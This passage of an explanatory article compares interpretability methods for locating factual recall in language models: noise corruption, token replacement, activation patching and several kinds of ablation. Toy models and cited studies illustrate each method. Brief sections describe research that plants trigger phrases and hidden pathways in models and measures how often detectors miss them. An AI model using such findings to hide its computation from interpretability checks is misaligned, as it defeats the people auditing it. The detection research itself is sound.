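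The network classifies both shifted B inputs as class A, as intended, but only the second shows how it normally recognizes that class. For the second input, the network reaches this answer through $u_1$, which also responds to a natural A input. For the first, it relies entirely on $u_3$, which no natural input activates.

Grant and colleagues then add a third class, C, and a context value to the network. The shifted first B input still gives A in some contexts but gives C in others, including ones where the context value would normally be too low to produce C. An experimenter who tested only contexts that give A would miss this change.

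They stress that whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim being tested. Suppose a restored MLP output brings back "Paris" through a hidden pathway. The experiment would still show that restoring the output was enough to recover the answer in that noisy run. But the claim that middle-layer MLPs recall facts is about ordinary prompts, and the experiment would not show that the model uses the same pathway on those.

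### Patched runs mix two prompts

Token replacement avoids unnatural activations in the corrupted run, because "The Colosseum is in" is an ordinary sentence. The patched run is different. If the experimenter restores one MLP output from the Eiffel Tower prompt, the stream at the last subject token becomes

$$h_{\text{patched}}^{(l)} = h_{\text{Colosseum}}^{(l-1)} + a_{\text{Colosseum}}^{(l)} + m_{\text{Eiffel}}^{(l)}$$

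Neither prompt produces this sum, and perhaps no prompt does. Restoring the whole hidden state gives that position a vector that a real prompt produces, but the vectors at the name's earlier tokens still come from the Colosseum prompt.

Grant and colleagues prove that patching single coordinates leads to unnatural activations under very general conditions. In their simplest case, the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ lie on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of the first point into the second gives $(r, r)$, which is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre and therefore outside the disc.

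They prove more generally that patching always stays inside the natural set only if the set contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately. Patching can build any such combination by copying in one coordinate at a time, each from a natural activation that has the desired value. If every copy leaves the activation natural, the final combination must be natural too. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes have this property.

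The same reasoning applies if each "coordinate" is a larger block, such as an MLP output or the vector at one position. Patched runs would always be natural only if every MLP output could occur naturally with every surrounding state. That is implausible here, because the same name determines both the output and the surrounding state. Replacing tokens therefore doesn't make the patched state natural, even though the corrupted input is.

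The theorem doesn't show how far outside the natural set a patched state falls, or whether the difference affects the answer. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, address the second point by measuring how much a component's effect depends on the rest of the run. Let $Y$ be the metric, with cl, $*$ and pt marking the clean, corrupted and patched runs, and let "ins" mark a clean run with one corrupted activation inserted. The interaction is

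$$\text{INT} = (Y_{\text{cl}} - Y_{\text{ins}}) - (Y_{\text{pt}} - Y_{*})$$

The first difference is the effect of inserting the corrupted activation, and the second is the effect of restoring the clean one. If the component contributed the same amount whatever surrounded it, they would be equal. The researchers prove an upper limit on the gap:

$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \times \text{(maximum curvature)}$$

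Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the clean and corrupted runs, and $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the component. The curvature measures how far the later layers' response is from linear.

In the task with names, the results depend on how far the corrupted prompt is from the original. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's attention heads by the effect of inserting corrupted activations, then by the effect of restoring clean ones. When the corrupted prompts swapped the two names, the rankings had a correlation of 0.919, where 1 would mean identical orders. When three unrelated names replaced the originals, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

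All of these prompts are ordinary sentences, so using natural text isn't enough to make a component's patching effect independent of its surroundings. For factual recall, swapping similar subjects should cause less interaction than swapping very different ones. Pairs like the Schreckhorn and Afghanistan in PairedFacts, where a country replaces a mountain, may therefore be a problem.

The researchers didn't test Gaussian noise. Before normalization, noise of $3s$ displaces an embedding about twice as far as substituting an unrelated token does, which would allow a larger interaction. After normalization, the noise displaces it less than the substitution does, as the earlier calculation shows. The inequality also gives only the maximum possible interaction, so it can't establish that the interaction is greater under noise.

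Mixing clean and corrupted runs may also produce effects in the wrong direction. In *Language-Switching Triggers*, a planted phrase makes an 8-billion-weight model switch from English to French. The researchers corrupted the phrase with noise, then restored the clean output of one MLP at a time at the last token. In layers 5 to 30, this moved the model's output 5% to 20% of the way in the wrong direction. They attribute this to a mismatch between the clean outputs and their corrupted surroundings, not to MLPs that suppress French, though the measurements alone don't rule out suppression.

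### Detecting a wrong mechanism

An experimenter can measure how far a patched activation lies from natural ones, but this distance doesn't show whether the model reached its answer in the normal way. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four models, ranging in size from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B.

Researchers tested models on choosing between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she". They planted 24 extra units in each modified version of a model and set them to stay inactive on every test prompt, so the model's behaviour on those prompts didn't change. After each intervention, they switched the planted units off and checked whether the answer changed. This showed which successful interventions had depended on a hidden pathway, something nobody knows for an unmodified model.

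Their detector is called Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC). It first records the range of each later MLP neuron at the final position on natural prompts with the same output. It then repeats the intervention with every neuron held inside its range and measures how much of the answer's lead disappears:

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\left(0,\; \text{sign}(\text{LD})\,(\text{LD} - \text{LD}_{\text{held}})\right)}{\text{median natural } |\text{LD}|}$$

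In a hypothetical example, an intervention gives a logit difference of 4, which falls to 1 when the neurons are kept within their usual range. If natural prompts typically have a difference of 5, HPC is the drop of 3 divided by 5, or 0.6. A value near 0 means the answer didn't depend on neurons leaving their usual range.

Liu and Chen report accuracy as the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a success that used a planted pathway than to one that didn't. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

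| Detector | Kind of pathway | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from natural activations | All kinds | 0.20 to 0.62 |
| HPC | Pushes single neurons out of range | 0.82 to 1.00 |
| HPC, three larger models | Every neuron stays in range | 0.39 to 0.70 |

Two common distance measures often did worse than chance. On the pronoun task, in all four models, successes that used a planted pathway lay closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can be enough to change the answer through a pathway, while a genuine change of answer often needs a larger one.

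HPC works well when a pathway drives individual neurons outside their natural range, but is much less reliable when each neuron has an ordinary value and only the combination is unusual. A version that first moves later activations towards nearby natural ones raised scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 on most of these harder cases, but remained near chance for pronouns in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B. Results for individual experiments also varied, and repeating one GPT-2 experiment on different hardware changed some scores by up to 0.21.

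*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that steering, patching and noising moved Gemma 3's activations by similar amounts at two neighbouring positions, although only one position strongly affected the model's stated confidence. This is good evidence against general disruption, which should affect both positions. But Liu and Chen's results show that moving activations by similar amounts doesn't guarantee that the model used its normal mechanism.

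Liu and Chen also tested models without planted pathways. They copied a whole hidden state from one natural prompt into another that differed in a single variable, as in an experiment with replaced subjects. In all four models, the contribution of out-of-range neurons exceeded a typical natural lead in 0.0% of the successful copies. Mixing hidden states from two similar prompts may therefore be mostly harmless, even though the result is unnatural.

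The check can miss a lot, however. In the models with planted pathways, it detected 80% to 94% of the cases with out-of-range neurons but at most 2.6% of those where every neuron stayed in range. It also doesn't cover attention or any position except the last, so it wouldn't detect a hidden pathway at the last subject token. Copying a whole hidden state is also a milder test than restoring five MLP outputs in another subject's stream.

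Liu and Chen didn't apply HPC to Gaussian noise or factual recall. The detector needs many natural prompts with the same output, which are easy to write for "he" and "she" but harder to collect for every city or company in a set of facts. Researchers could still use it to compare Gaussian noise and token replacement on a smaller set of facts with repeated answers, such as many landmarks in Paris and many in Rome.

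### Prompts that models can repair

A model can sometimes handle inputs unlike those it was trained on. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers without MLPs to continue number sequences, using only undamaged sequences. The main model still continued about half the test sequences correctly when 40% of the numbers were corrupted.

They also studied five language models with 1 to 32 billion weights, damaging questions and passages by deleting words, swapping in function words, scrambling spellings or inserting irrelevant sentences. A simple classifier could detect damaged prompts from the earliest layers, with scores of about 0.96 to 1.00 on the same scale as above. The models still answered many of these prompts correctly, so a detectable abnormality in the hidden states does not by itself show that the later computation has failed.

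Successful and failed repairs differed in how the output responded to the damage. Garg and Beck moved the hidden state at the last token gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one and compared the change in the answer's logit with a straight-line prediction. A quarter of the way, the prediction was accurate for both groups. At the full distance in the final layer, its error was about six to eight times as large for failed repairs as for successful ones.

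Factual recall experiments depend on such failures, because the corruption has to remove the answer before a patch can restore it. If noise and replaced subjects also push the model into strongly curved regions, interactions with the rest of the run could be large under either corruption. Garg and Beck used damaged text instead of Gaussian noise, and their prompts contained information that could help with the repair. Running the same straight-line test on PairedFacts would show whether the model responds more irregularly to noise than to a replaced subject.

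## What noise removes and what a replacement subject leaves in place

The two corruptions could give different maps even if every component kept working normally, because they change different things. Gaussian noise removes most of what the subject's tokens convey: that they name a landmark, that the landmark is in Europe, and which landmark it is. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum changes only which landmark it is. Unlike noise, the swap also adds evidence for Rome.

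Adding noise therefore tests which activations get the model from an unreadable name to "Paris", while replacing the subject with the Colosseum tests which activations make the difference between "Paris" and "Rome". *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, makes the general point that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task".

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that respond to the difference between the two people, but misses components that detect a political leader or prepare the model to name a country, since these do the same thing in both runs.

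An experiment on another task shows that a corruption can remove the specific answer and leave its type intact. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), Gemma-2 2B had to infer from examples that it should capitalize a word. When the researchers disturbed the rule but not the type of output, the model's wrong answers were still capitalized words. When they disturbed both, the model produced other tokens.

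### A toy model with three layers

In this invented example, a model chooses among 50 cities, each starting with a logit of 0. Three layers each add 2 to the logit of the subject's city. When the subject is the Eiffel Tower, the logit for "Paris" therefore reaches 6, which gives "Paris" a probability of 0.892.

Suppose noise silences all three layers. Every city then has a probability of 1/50, and restoring one layer gives

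$$P(\text{Paris}) = \frac{e^2}{e^2 + 49} = 0.131$$

With the Colosseum as the subject, the three layers all support Rome, which reaches 6. Restoring one layer takes 2 away from Rome and gives 2 to Paris:

$$P(\text{Paris}) = \frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^4 + 48} = 0.067$$

| Toy run | Logit of Paris | Logit of Rome | P(Paris) | Logit difference | Normalized effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0 | 0 | 0.020 | 0 | |
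| Noise, one layer restored | 2 | 0 | 0.131 | 2 | 2/6 = 1/3 |
| Replacement | 0 | 6 | 0.002 | −6 | |
| Replacement, one layer restored | 2 | 4 | 0.067 | −2 | 4/12 = 1/3 |

The layer makes the same contribution in both experiments, but the softmax alone makes it look 1.7 times as important under noise when importance is measured in probability. The distortion also depends on how much the experimenter restores. With two layers restored, the probability rises by 0.507 under noise and 0.494 under replacement, so the gap almost disappears.

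The normalized logit difference rises by one third under both corruptions, so the softmax can't explain the gap that Zhang and Nanda found on that metric.

Half of the recovery under replacement comes from removing support for Rome. Setting one layer's output to zero would raise the logit difference from −6 to −4 under replacement but would not change it under noise.

The toy model's two assumptions have some support in real models. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied factual recall mainly in Pythia-2.8b and found several mechanisms whose contributions add up at the last position. Some attention heads there read mostly from the relation's words and raise many possible answers, such as a range of countries, whatever the subject, so the toy model can start with 50 cities already ahead of the rest of the vocabulary. When the researchers patched the strongest of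 these heads, performance didn't fall on average, so neither way of corrupting the subject is likely to reveal them. The evidence that contributions add up is less direct for the disputed middle MLPs, because the researchers measured contributions at the end of the prompt, not at the subject.

### A component that recognizes only the type

We can add a fourth component to the toy model. It raises the logits of the same ten European cities by 2 whenever the subject is a European landmark, regardless of which landmark it is.

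Noise suppresses this component's output, and restoring it alone raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.020 to 0.065. Replacing the subject with the Colosseum leaves the component's output the same as in the clean run, so restoring it has no effect. Both results are correct, because the component raises the probability of "Paris" when the model has no information about the subject but doesn't help distinguish Paris from Rome.

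With the logit difference, the result under noise depends on which wrong answer is compared with "Paris". Restoring the component raises "Paris" by 2 relative to "Tokyo", but doesn't raise it relative to "Rome". If the replacement subject were a landmark in Tokyo, the swap would also turn the component off, and restoring it would show an effect under both corruptions. A component that only raises the logits of a class of answers therefore can't explain why noise gives a higher peak in the logit difference, which requires an interaction between components.

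### How an interaction brings the gap back

We can add a later step to the three-layer example that adds 3 to whichever city is ahead, or nothing if all cities are tied. On the clean prompt, "Paris" now reaches 9.

Under noise, no city is ahead and the logit difference (Paris minus Rome) is 0. Restoring one layer puts Paris ahead, so the later step adds 3 to Paris, and the logit difference reaches 5 out of a possible 9. Under replacement, Rome starts 9 ahead. Restoring one layer leaves Rome ahead by 4 to 2, so the later step still adds 3 to Rome. The logit difference moves from −9 to −5, a change of 4 out of a possible 18.

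The normalized effects are 0.56 and 0.22. Their ratio, 2.5, is within the range of two to five that Zhang and Nanda found. Every component still works, but the other two layers are still supplying evidence for Rome, which prevents the later step from responding to the restored evidence for Paris.

In this version of the toy model, restoring two of the three layers gives 0.78 under both corruptions, so the gap closes once the restored layers outweigh the others. In GPT-2 XL, the gap remained with windows of ten MLP layers. That result doesn't rule out competition between answers, because ten of 48 MLP layers may not be enough to outweigh the evidence from the rest of the model.

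A component that recognizes landmarks could also create a gap between the results of the two methods. Suppose that a later attention head copies the city only if this component has marked the subject as a landmark. Suppose also that noise removes the mark but leaves enough of the name for each of the three layers to add 1 to "Paris" instead of 2. The head then copies nothing in the noisy run. Restoring the mark lets it copy the weaker evidence, which raises the logit difference from 0 to 3, half of its clean value of 6. Replacing the subject with the Colosseum leaves the mark in place, so restoring it changes nothing.

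If the noise leaves no trace of the name, however, the same arrangement produces a higher peak with replacement than with noise. Restoring one city layer in the noisy run has no effect, because the mark is missing and the head doesn't copy that layer's output without it.

| Interaction in the toy model | Restored component | Noise | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One city layer | 0.33 | 0.33 |
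| Later step favours the leading city | One city layer | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Head needs the landmark mark, noise leaves a trace of the name | Landmark component | 0.50 | 0 |
| Head needs the landmark mark, noise leaves no trace | One city layer | 0 | 0.33 |

The values are normalized logit differences. They show that working components could produce the measured gap, but not that this happens in GPT-2 XL. The explanation is also very flexible, because a suitable interaction could account for a higher peak under either corruption.

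There is some evidence from a real model that general information about a subject can be in place without its identity. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for single MLP neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that respond consistently to one person or place. They replaced the name in a question such as "Who is the spouse of X?" with a placeholder and gave the placeholder an average vector computed over many subjects. They then activated one neuron at that position. On 109 questions that the model could answer when given the real name, a correct answer appeared among its top five tokens this often:

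| State at the placeholder | Correct answer in the top five |
|---|---|
| Average vector only | 1.8% |
| Average vector and the right subject's neuron | 63.3% |
| Average vector and another subject's neuron | 1.8% |

The average vector contained little information about which subject the question concerned, and activating a single neuron often supplied it. Yona and colleagues caution that the neuron was steering a state that already resembled a subject, not creating one from nothing. A replacement subject also leaves such a state in place, but strong noise may not, so the same neuron could have quite different effects in the two experiments. The selection was favourable, however, because the researchers kept only the 131 of 200 subjects whose neuron had passed an earlier test. They also chose the activation strength separately for each subject and found weaker effects in other models.

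### Choosing the replacement subject

Token replacement covers many different experiments, because the choice of replacement subject determines what differs between the two prompts. If a tennis player replaces Michael Jordan, the sport changes but the subject is still an athlete, which is no longer true if the replacement is the physicist Stephen Hawking. Chughtai and colleagues found attention heads that extract "basketball" for Jordan even when the prompt asks for his country, while the sport head they examined extracted no sport for Hawking. Replacing Jordan with Hawking should therefore reveal components that respond to athletes in general, while replacing him with a tennis player would leave those components unchanged.

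Even a closely matched swap usually changes several facts at once. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset for separating such facts, which includes 3,552 cities with their countries, continents, languages, time zones and coordinates. If an experimenter replaces Paris with Tokyo and a patch restores "Europe", the patch might carry the continent, the country or the identity of Paris. *RAVEL* separates these possibilities by testing the same internal feature with several questions. If a feature encodes only the continent, inserting Tokyo's value into a prompt about Paris should make the model say that Paris is in Asia, but still say that people there speak French.

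The two subjects also have to have different answers. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum work as a pair for questions about cities or countries, but not continents. Both are in Europe, so swapping one for the other would not change the correct answer, and there would be nothing to restore.

*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compares several kinds of replacement in models trained on protein sequences. Many proteins contain the same segment twice, and the models can use one copy to fill in a missing amino acid in the other. The researchers corrupted the intact copy by replacing amino acids with similar ones, replacing half of them with very dissimilar ones, shuffling the segment, or blanking it out. They then searched for the components that the model ESM-3 needed to retain 85% of its performance.

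The same core of components appeared under all four corruptions. For natural, imperfect repeats, the similar replacements gave the smallest set, and most of its components also appeared in the larger sets. This would be expected if a cruder corruption removes additional information and so adds components to the map. However, the comparison didn't include Gaussian noise, and finding a repeated segment is a different task from recalling a fact.

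Experimenters also choose whether to use a replacement subject for which the model knows the answer. In the first toy model, suppose the replacement is a landmark in Rome that the model only half knows, so each layer adds 1 to "Rome" instead of 2. Restoring one layer then raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.014 to 0.118, close to the result with noise, and the normalized effect is still one third. If the landmark is unknown and the layers add nothing, the result is the same as with noise.

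However, real models don't treat unknown subjects as neutral. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Gemma 2 using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into more interpretable directions. They found directions that become active for subjects the model knows and others for subjects it doesn't. The "unknown" direction was active for "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men", although both names are almost identical to famous ones. Strengthening it reduced attention to the subject from later heads, which normally carry the subject's attributes to the end of the prompt.

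Replacing the subject with an unknown name can therefore remove the competing answer but add a signal that suppresses recall. The map would then include both components that detect familiar names and components that supply the city. A noised name might trigger the same signal, which would make noise more like an unknown subject than a blank.

Unknown landmarks would also help test the competition explanation. If competition from Rome flattens the peak in the middle MLPs, the peak should return when the replacement is a landmark whose city the model can't recall. If it didn't return, competition would be a less likely explanation, unless the signal for unknown names was suppressing the answer. The experimenter could check this by measuring the later heads' attention to the subject.

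The replacement map also depends on which words the two names share. If "Michael Phelps" replaces "Michael Jordan", every activation at "Michael" is the same in both runs, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Restoring any of those activations therefore has no effect, whereas noise damages "Michael" too. Pairs that begin with the same word would thus shift the replacement map towards the end of the name. In Zhang and Nanda's experiment, replacement did give the last subject token a larger lead than noise did. Shared words may not be the reason, because the subjects in the four pairs they print have no words in common.

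When the original and replacement subjects end in the same word, as "The Eiffel Tower" and "The CN Tower" do, the last subject token has the same embedding in both runs, and its activations can differ only through attention to the earlier words. Restoring the first MLP at that token should therefore have a smaller effect than it does after noise, which also corrupts the embedding of "Tower". Using such pairs could reduce the large effects in the first few layers that make the maps harder to read.

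### The practical case for noise

An experimenter can add noise to any subject's name without finding a replacement of the same length. Zhang and Nanda matched their 145 pairs under GPT-2's tokenizer, so anyone using a model with a different tokenizer would have to recheck every pair. To add noise, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* needed only one estimate of the spread of the embeddings for each of its four models.

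In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, the researchers went through CounterFact in random order until they had 256 usable facts for each model. This took only 390 records for Qwen3 and 581 for Mixtral, even though the answers had to be single tokens and the noise had to have a sufficient effect. Software is also making replacement easier. The automatic name swaps in *CircuitKIT* typically keep the number of tokens the same, but the experimenter still has to check whether the model can recall facts about the new subject.

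With noise, the experimenter can also compare "Paris" with several wrong answers, such as "Tokyo" and "Rome" in the toy model, without having promoted any of them. The expert-aware study used only one wrong answer per fact and a single draw of noise, and lists both as limitations.

The same study tested whether a patch carries information about the particular fact. In Qwen3, the researchers restored the contribution of a single expert MLP at the end of the prompt. The logit difference rose by 0.463 when the contribution came from the same fact, but fell by 0.032 when it came from a different one. A component that raised the logit difference equally for every fact would have done so in both cases.

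A stricter test would copy the activation from a prompt about another fact of the same type. For example, copying an activation from the Colosseum prompt into the noisy Eiffel Tower run would restore the information that the subject is a European landmark. If this brought back much of the probability of "Paris", part of the original patch's effect would be due to information about the type of landmark.

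Heimersheim and Nanda prefer corrupted prompts to noise because experimenters can choose which properties of the prompt to change and which to keep, while adding noise to the subject doesn't let them separate these properties. Translating "The Colosseum is in" into Italian can show where the model represents the language, and replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre can show where it handles the landmark. Comparing "is in the city of" with "is in the country of" shows where the model selects which attribute to recall.

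They recommend using several contrasts instead of relying on one. When searching for components, they recommend small changes, which make it easier to work out what each component responds to. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend a wide range of prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. The experimenter then corrupts the components outside the circuit and checks that the model still gives the right answer.

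An experiment could replace the Eiffel Tower with gradually less similar subjects, starting with the Colosseum, then the Taj Mahal, then a company or a person. A component that first appears in the results with the Taj Mahal may respond to the landmark's continent, and one that first appears with the company may respond to the subject being a landmark. Averaging over many European landmarks would not reveal either component, because all of those replacements keep the same continent and type.

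## Resampling, averages and fitted constants

Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum gives the model evidence for Rome, so the map depends partly on the experimenter's choice of replacement. Other methods remove an activation without choosing a particular substitute, by setting it to zero, to an average, to its value on a random prompt, or to a constant fitted to change the model's output as little as possible.

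Researchers call these replacements ablations. In the table, $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the value of a component on the prompt $x$, and $X'$ is a random prompt from the same dataset, independent of $x$. The component can be an attention head, an MLP layer or, as in most experiments on factual recall, the embeddings of the subject's tokens.

| Method | Replacement for $\mathcal{A}(x)$ | Depends on $x$? |
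|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | No |
| Mean ablation | $E[\mathcal{A}(X')]$ | No |
| Resampling | $\mathcal{A}(X')$ | No |
| Fitted constant | $a^*$ | No |
| Noise corruption | $\mathcal{A}(x)$ + noise | Yes |
| Token replacement | $\mathcal{A}(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is the paired prompt | Yes |

Li and Janson introduced the fitted constant in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They define it as

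$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; E_X\left[\mathcal{L}\left(M_{\mathcal{A}}(X, a),\, M(X)\right)\right]$$

where $M(X)$ is the model's ordinary output, $M_{\mathcal{A}}(X, a)$ is its output with the component set to $a$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them, for instance as a KL divergence. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so they start from the mean and improve it step by step on a set of prompts.

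### Resampling and causal scrubbing

Statisticians were resampling a model's inputs to measure their importance by 2001. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organization published in 2022, applied resampling to activations inside a network. Their procedure tests a hypothesis about how the network works:

1. The experimenter states which activations matter for a behaviour and what each of them represents.
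2. Every activation that shouldn't matter gets the value it has on a random input.
3. Every activation that should represent some feature gets the value it has on a random input that shares the feature.
4. If the hypothesis is right, the network performs as well as before.

Suppose the hypothesis is that the layer-15 state at the last subject token represents the city and nothing else that matters for the answer. If that's right, the state from a prompt about the Louvre should work as well as the one from the Eiffel Tower prompt. But passing this test wouldn't show that the hypothesis is true, because the Louvre state would also work if it represented the landmark and later layers looked up the city, which is Paris for both landmarks.

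Chan and colleagues prefer resampling because an activation from a random prompt keeps all its usual properties except its connection with the current answer. In the appendix to *Causal Scrubbing*, they give three objections to zeros and averages. One is that both can lie far from any value the component normally takes. If the activations formed a ring, for example, their mean would be in the empty middle. Another is that the effect on performance can be arbitrary. If a model that predicts numbers gives larger answers when a component is at its mean, mean ablation will look harmful on data where its predictions are already too high and helpful where they are too low.

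The third objection is that a constant removes variation that the model may respond to. Chan and colleagues imagine a model that normally uses modules M1 and M2 but has learned to fall back on M3 when M2 is switched off. Setting M2 to zero activates the fallback, so M2 appears to do nothing. Resampling M2 instead gives the model a misleading value, and performance drops.

Redwood Research also argues that the noise in causal tracing takes the model off-distribution and may have no effect on activations much larger than the noise. The second criticism barely applies to Meng and colleagues, who set the noise at three times the embeddings' standard deviation. The post also describes causal tracing as corrupting every node in the network, but Meng and colleagues added noise only to the subject's embeddings.

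### Total and partial ablation

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement value is independent of the prompt, and partial if it isn't. Ablations that use zeros, averages, resampled values or fitted constants are all total. The replacement value contains no information about which prompt the model is processing, but the rest of the prompt still provides that information.

Noise corruption is partial because the original embedding is still in the sum. GPT-2 XL's embeddings have 1,600 components. If, as before, the embeddings have standard deviation $s$ and the noise has standard deviation $3s$, two unrelated embeddings are about $57s$ apart. The noised vector would end up closer to the wrong one only if the noise moved it more than $28s$ in that direction, which is over nine standard deviations. A program that compared the vector with all of the roughly 50,000 token embeddings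 would therefore almost always identify the token. GPT-2 XL loses most of this information in practice because it never learned to make that comparison.

Token replacement is a partial ablation for a different reason. The experimenter chooses the Colosseum because it resembles the Eiffel Tower, so the new activations still indicate a European landmark. If every prompt had the same wording and the experimenter drew the new subject completely at random, token replacement would be the same as resampling the subject, and the ablation would be total.

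Resampling works less well when the prompts have different structures, because the new activation brings in information about another sentence. Li and Janson found circuits in GPT-2 small for two tasks, completing a sentence with the right name and choosing a later year. When they resampled everything outside each circuit, the loss was 1.78 on the name task, whose prompts follow several templates, and 0.056 on the year task, which has only one template. CounterFact's prompts also vary in wording, so resampling whole layers across them would have the same problem.

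### Deletion and spoofing

Replacing an activation can damage the output through deletion, which removes information the model needs, or through spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Spoofing either makes the model process the prompt as a different one or creates a conflict unlike anything in training. For example, swapping in the Colosseum makes the model process the prompt as one about Rome, while restoring an Eiffel Tower MLP output in the middle of a Colosseum run may create a conflict.

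If a model can answer only "Paris" or "Rome" and relies entirely on one component to locate the Eiffel Tower, pure deletion of that component should make it give each city a probability of 50%. The KL divergence from its original certainty about Paris is then $\log 2$, or 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value for the Colosseum, the model becomes certain of Rome and the divergence is infinite, although the component has lost no more information about the Eiffel Tower than it did under pure deletion.

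*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in models, favours counterfactual prompts partly because, unlike noise or constants, they set components only to values they really take. The Colosseum example complicates this reason, since its value is one of those and still misleads the model. Li and Janson, much like Grant and colleagues, think an unusual combination of activations matters only if it affects later computation.

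The fitted constant keeps spoofing to a minimum, and the proof is short. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss over prompts when the component is fixed at $a$. A total ablation replaces the component with a value $R$ that is independent of the prompt, so its average loss is

$$E_R[g(R)] \;\ge\; \min_a g(a) = g(a^*)$$

For example, if resampling picks equally often among three values with losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1, its average loss is 0.6. Always using the first value would give 0.2, and the best constant might do better. The proof needs independence because otherwise a value's loss would depend on which prompts it was paired with. Noise and token replacement can break this independence by leaving useful information in place, so they can do less damage than the best constant.

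Total ablation removes all information about the prompt from the component, so Li and Janson attribute all the extra loss under zeros, averages or resampling to spoofing. The fitted constant may still cause some spoofing if every possible value conveys something. Li and Janson measured the loss from ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs on the task with names. For token replacement, they swapped in unrelated names.

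| Replacement | Average added loss | Fitted constant's loss as a share of this one, median component | Rank correlation with token replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampling | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Token replacement | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Fitted constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation does about nine times as much damage as the constant. Token replacement does only slightly more damage than the constant at the median, but its average loss is eight times as high. A minority of components must therefore do far more damage when they carry the wrong names than when they carry a constant.

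These figures are a reason to be cautious about the zero-ablation results on factual recall from Choe and colleagues, who set attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in five consecutive layers. They then counted how many of the model's top tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. That count could drop because the layers' information was lost, or because the zeros themselves affected later layers.

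Li and Janson also compared hand-found circuits with the best circuits of the same size that their search could find. Under the fitted constant, the best circuit's loss was 29% lower on names and 42% lower on years. Under averages, resampling or token replacement, even circuits smaller than the hand-found ones had losses 84% to 85% lower on names and 70% to 84% lower on years. They count this in favour of the constant because, they argue, careful manual work probably found the important components. But hand-found circuits are an imperfect reference, and a replacement that does little damage will also make the circuits' omissions look less serious.

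Li and Janson disagree more fundamentally with Redwood Research about what it means for a component to be important. In the example with the fallback module, Redwood Research wants to know whether the intact model uses M2, and it does. Li and Janson want to know how well the model could perform without M2, and it performs almost as well. A constant that activates the fallback is therefore a mistake for Redwood Research's purpose but the right choice for Li and Janson's. This matters less in causal tracing, where the experimenter ablates the subject's name, because the name usually occurs only once in the prompt and the model has no other copy to fall back on.

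### The fitted constant on factual recall

Li and Janson repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL with a constant in place of noise. They combined prompts from Meng and colleagues with similar ones from later work and kept those the model completed correctly. In the corrupted run, they gave every subject token the same fitted vector. They fitted the constants on 60% of the prompts and compared the two methods on the other 40%.

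The correct answer had an average probability of 30.6% in the clean run. Noise lowered this by 18.3 percentage points to 12.3%, and the constant lowered it by 21.9 points to 8.7%. The remaining 8.7% presumably comes from the relation's words. The higher probability under noise is consistent with the name still being partly readable.

They measured recovery as a share of the lost probability:

$$\text{recovery} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{E[\max(0,\, P_{\text{cl}} - P_{\text{pt}})]}{E[P_{\text{cl}}] - E[P_*]}\right)$$

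(The paper prints the outer operation as a minimum, which would make positive values impossible, so it must be a misprint.) The inner maximum means that a patch earns no extra credit for raising the answer above its clean probability. These are the results for windows of five layers:

| Restored outputs | Noise | Fitted constant |
|---|---|---|
| Attention at the last prompt token, highest window | 20.2% | 42.6% |
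| Attention at the last prompt token, average of windows centred on layers 15 to 23 | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| MLPs at all subject tokens | 33.8% | 35.2% |
| MLPs at the last subject token | 19.3% | 11.1% |

At the last prompt token, the constant produces a much sharper map than noise does. Under the constant, the window with the largest effect covers layers 30 to 34, and its effect is 25 times the average for the middle layers, compared with about three times under noise. This window is centred on layer 32, where Meng and colleagues found their late site, so that site doesn't depend on the noise.

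Restoring attention layer 30, 32 or 34 alone recovers more than 8% of the lost probability, much more than restoring any other layer does. These three layers aren't adjacent, which a five-layer window would have hidden.

The results for the early site support the original claim less strongly. Restoring MLPs across the whole name recovers about a third of the lost probability under either corruption, so the subject's MLPs do matter. But restoring them at the last subject token alone recovers 57% of that amount under noise and only 32% under the constant. Li and Janson conclude that the earlier tokens may be more important than Meng and colleagues thought.

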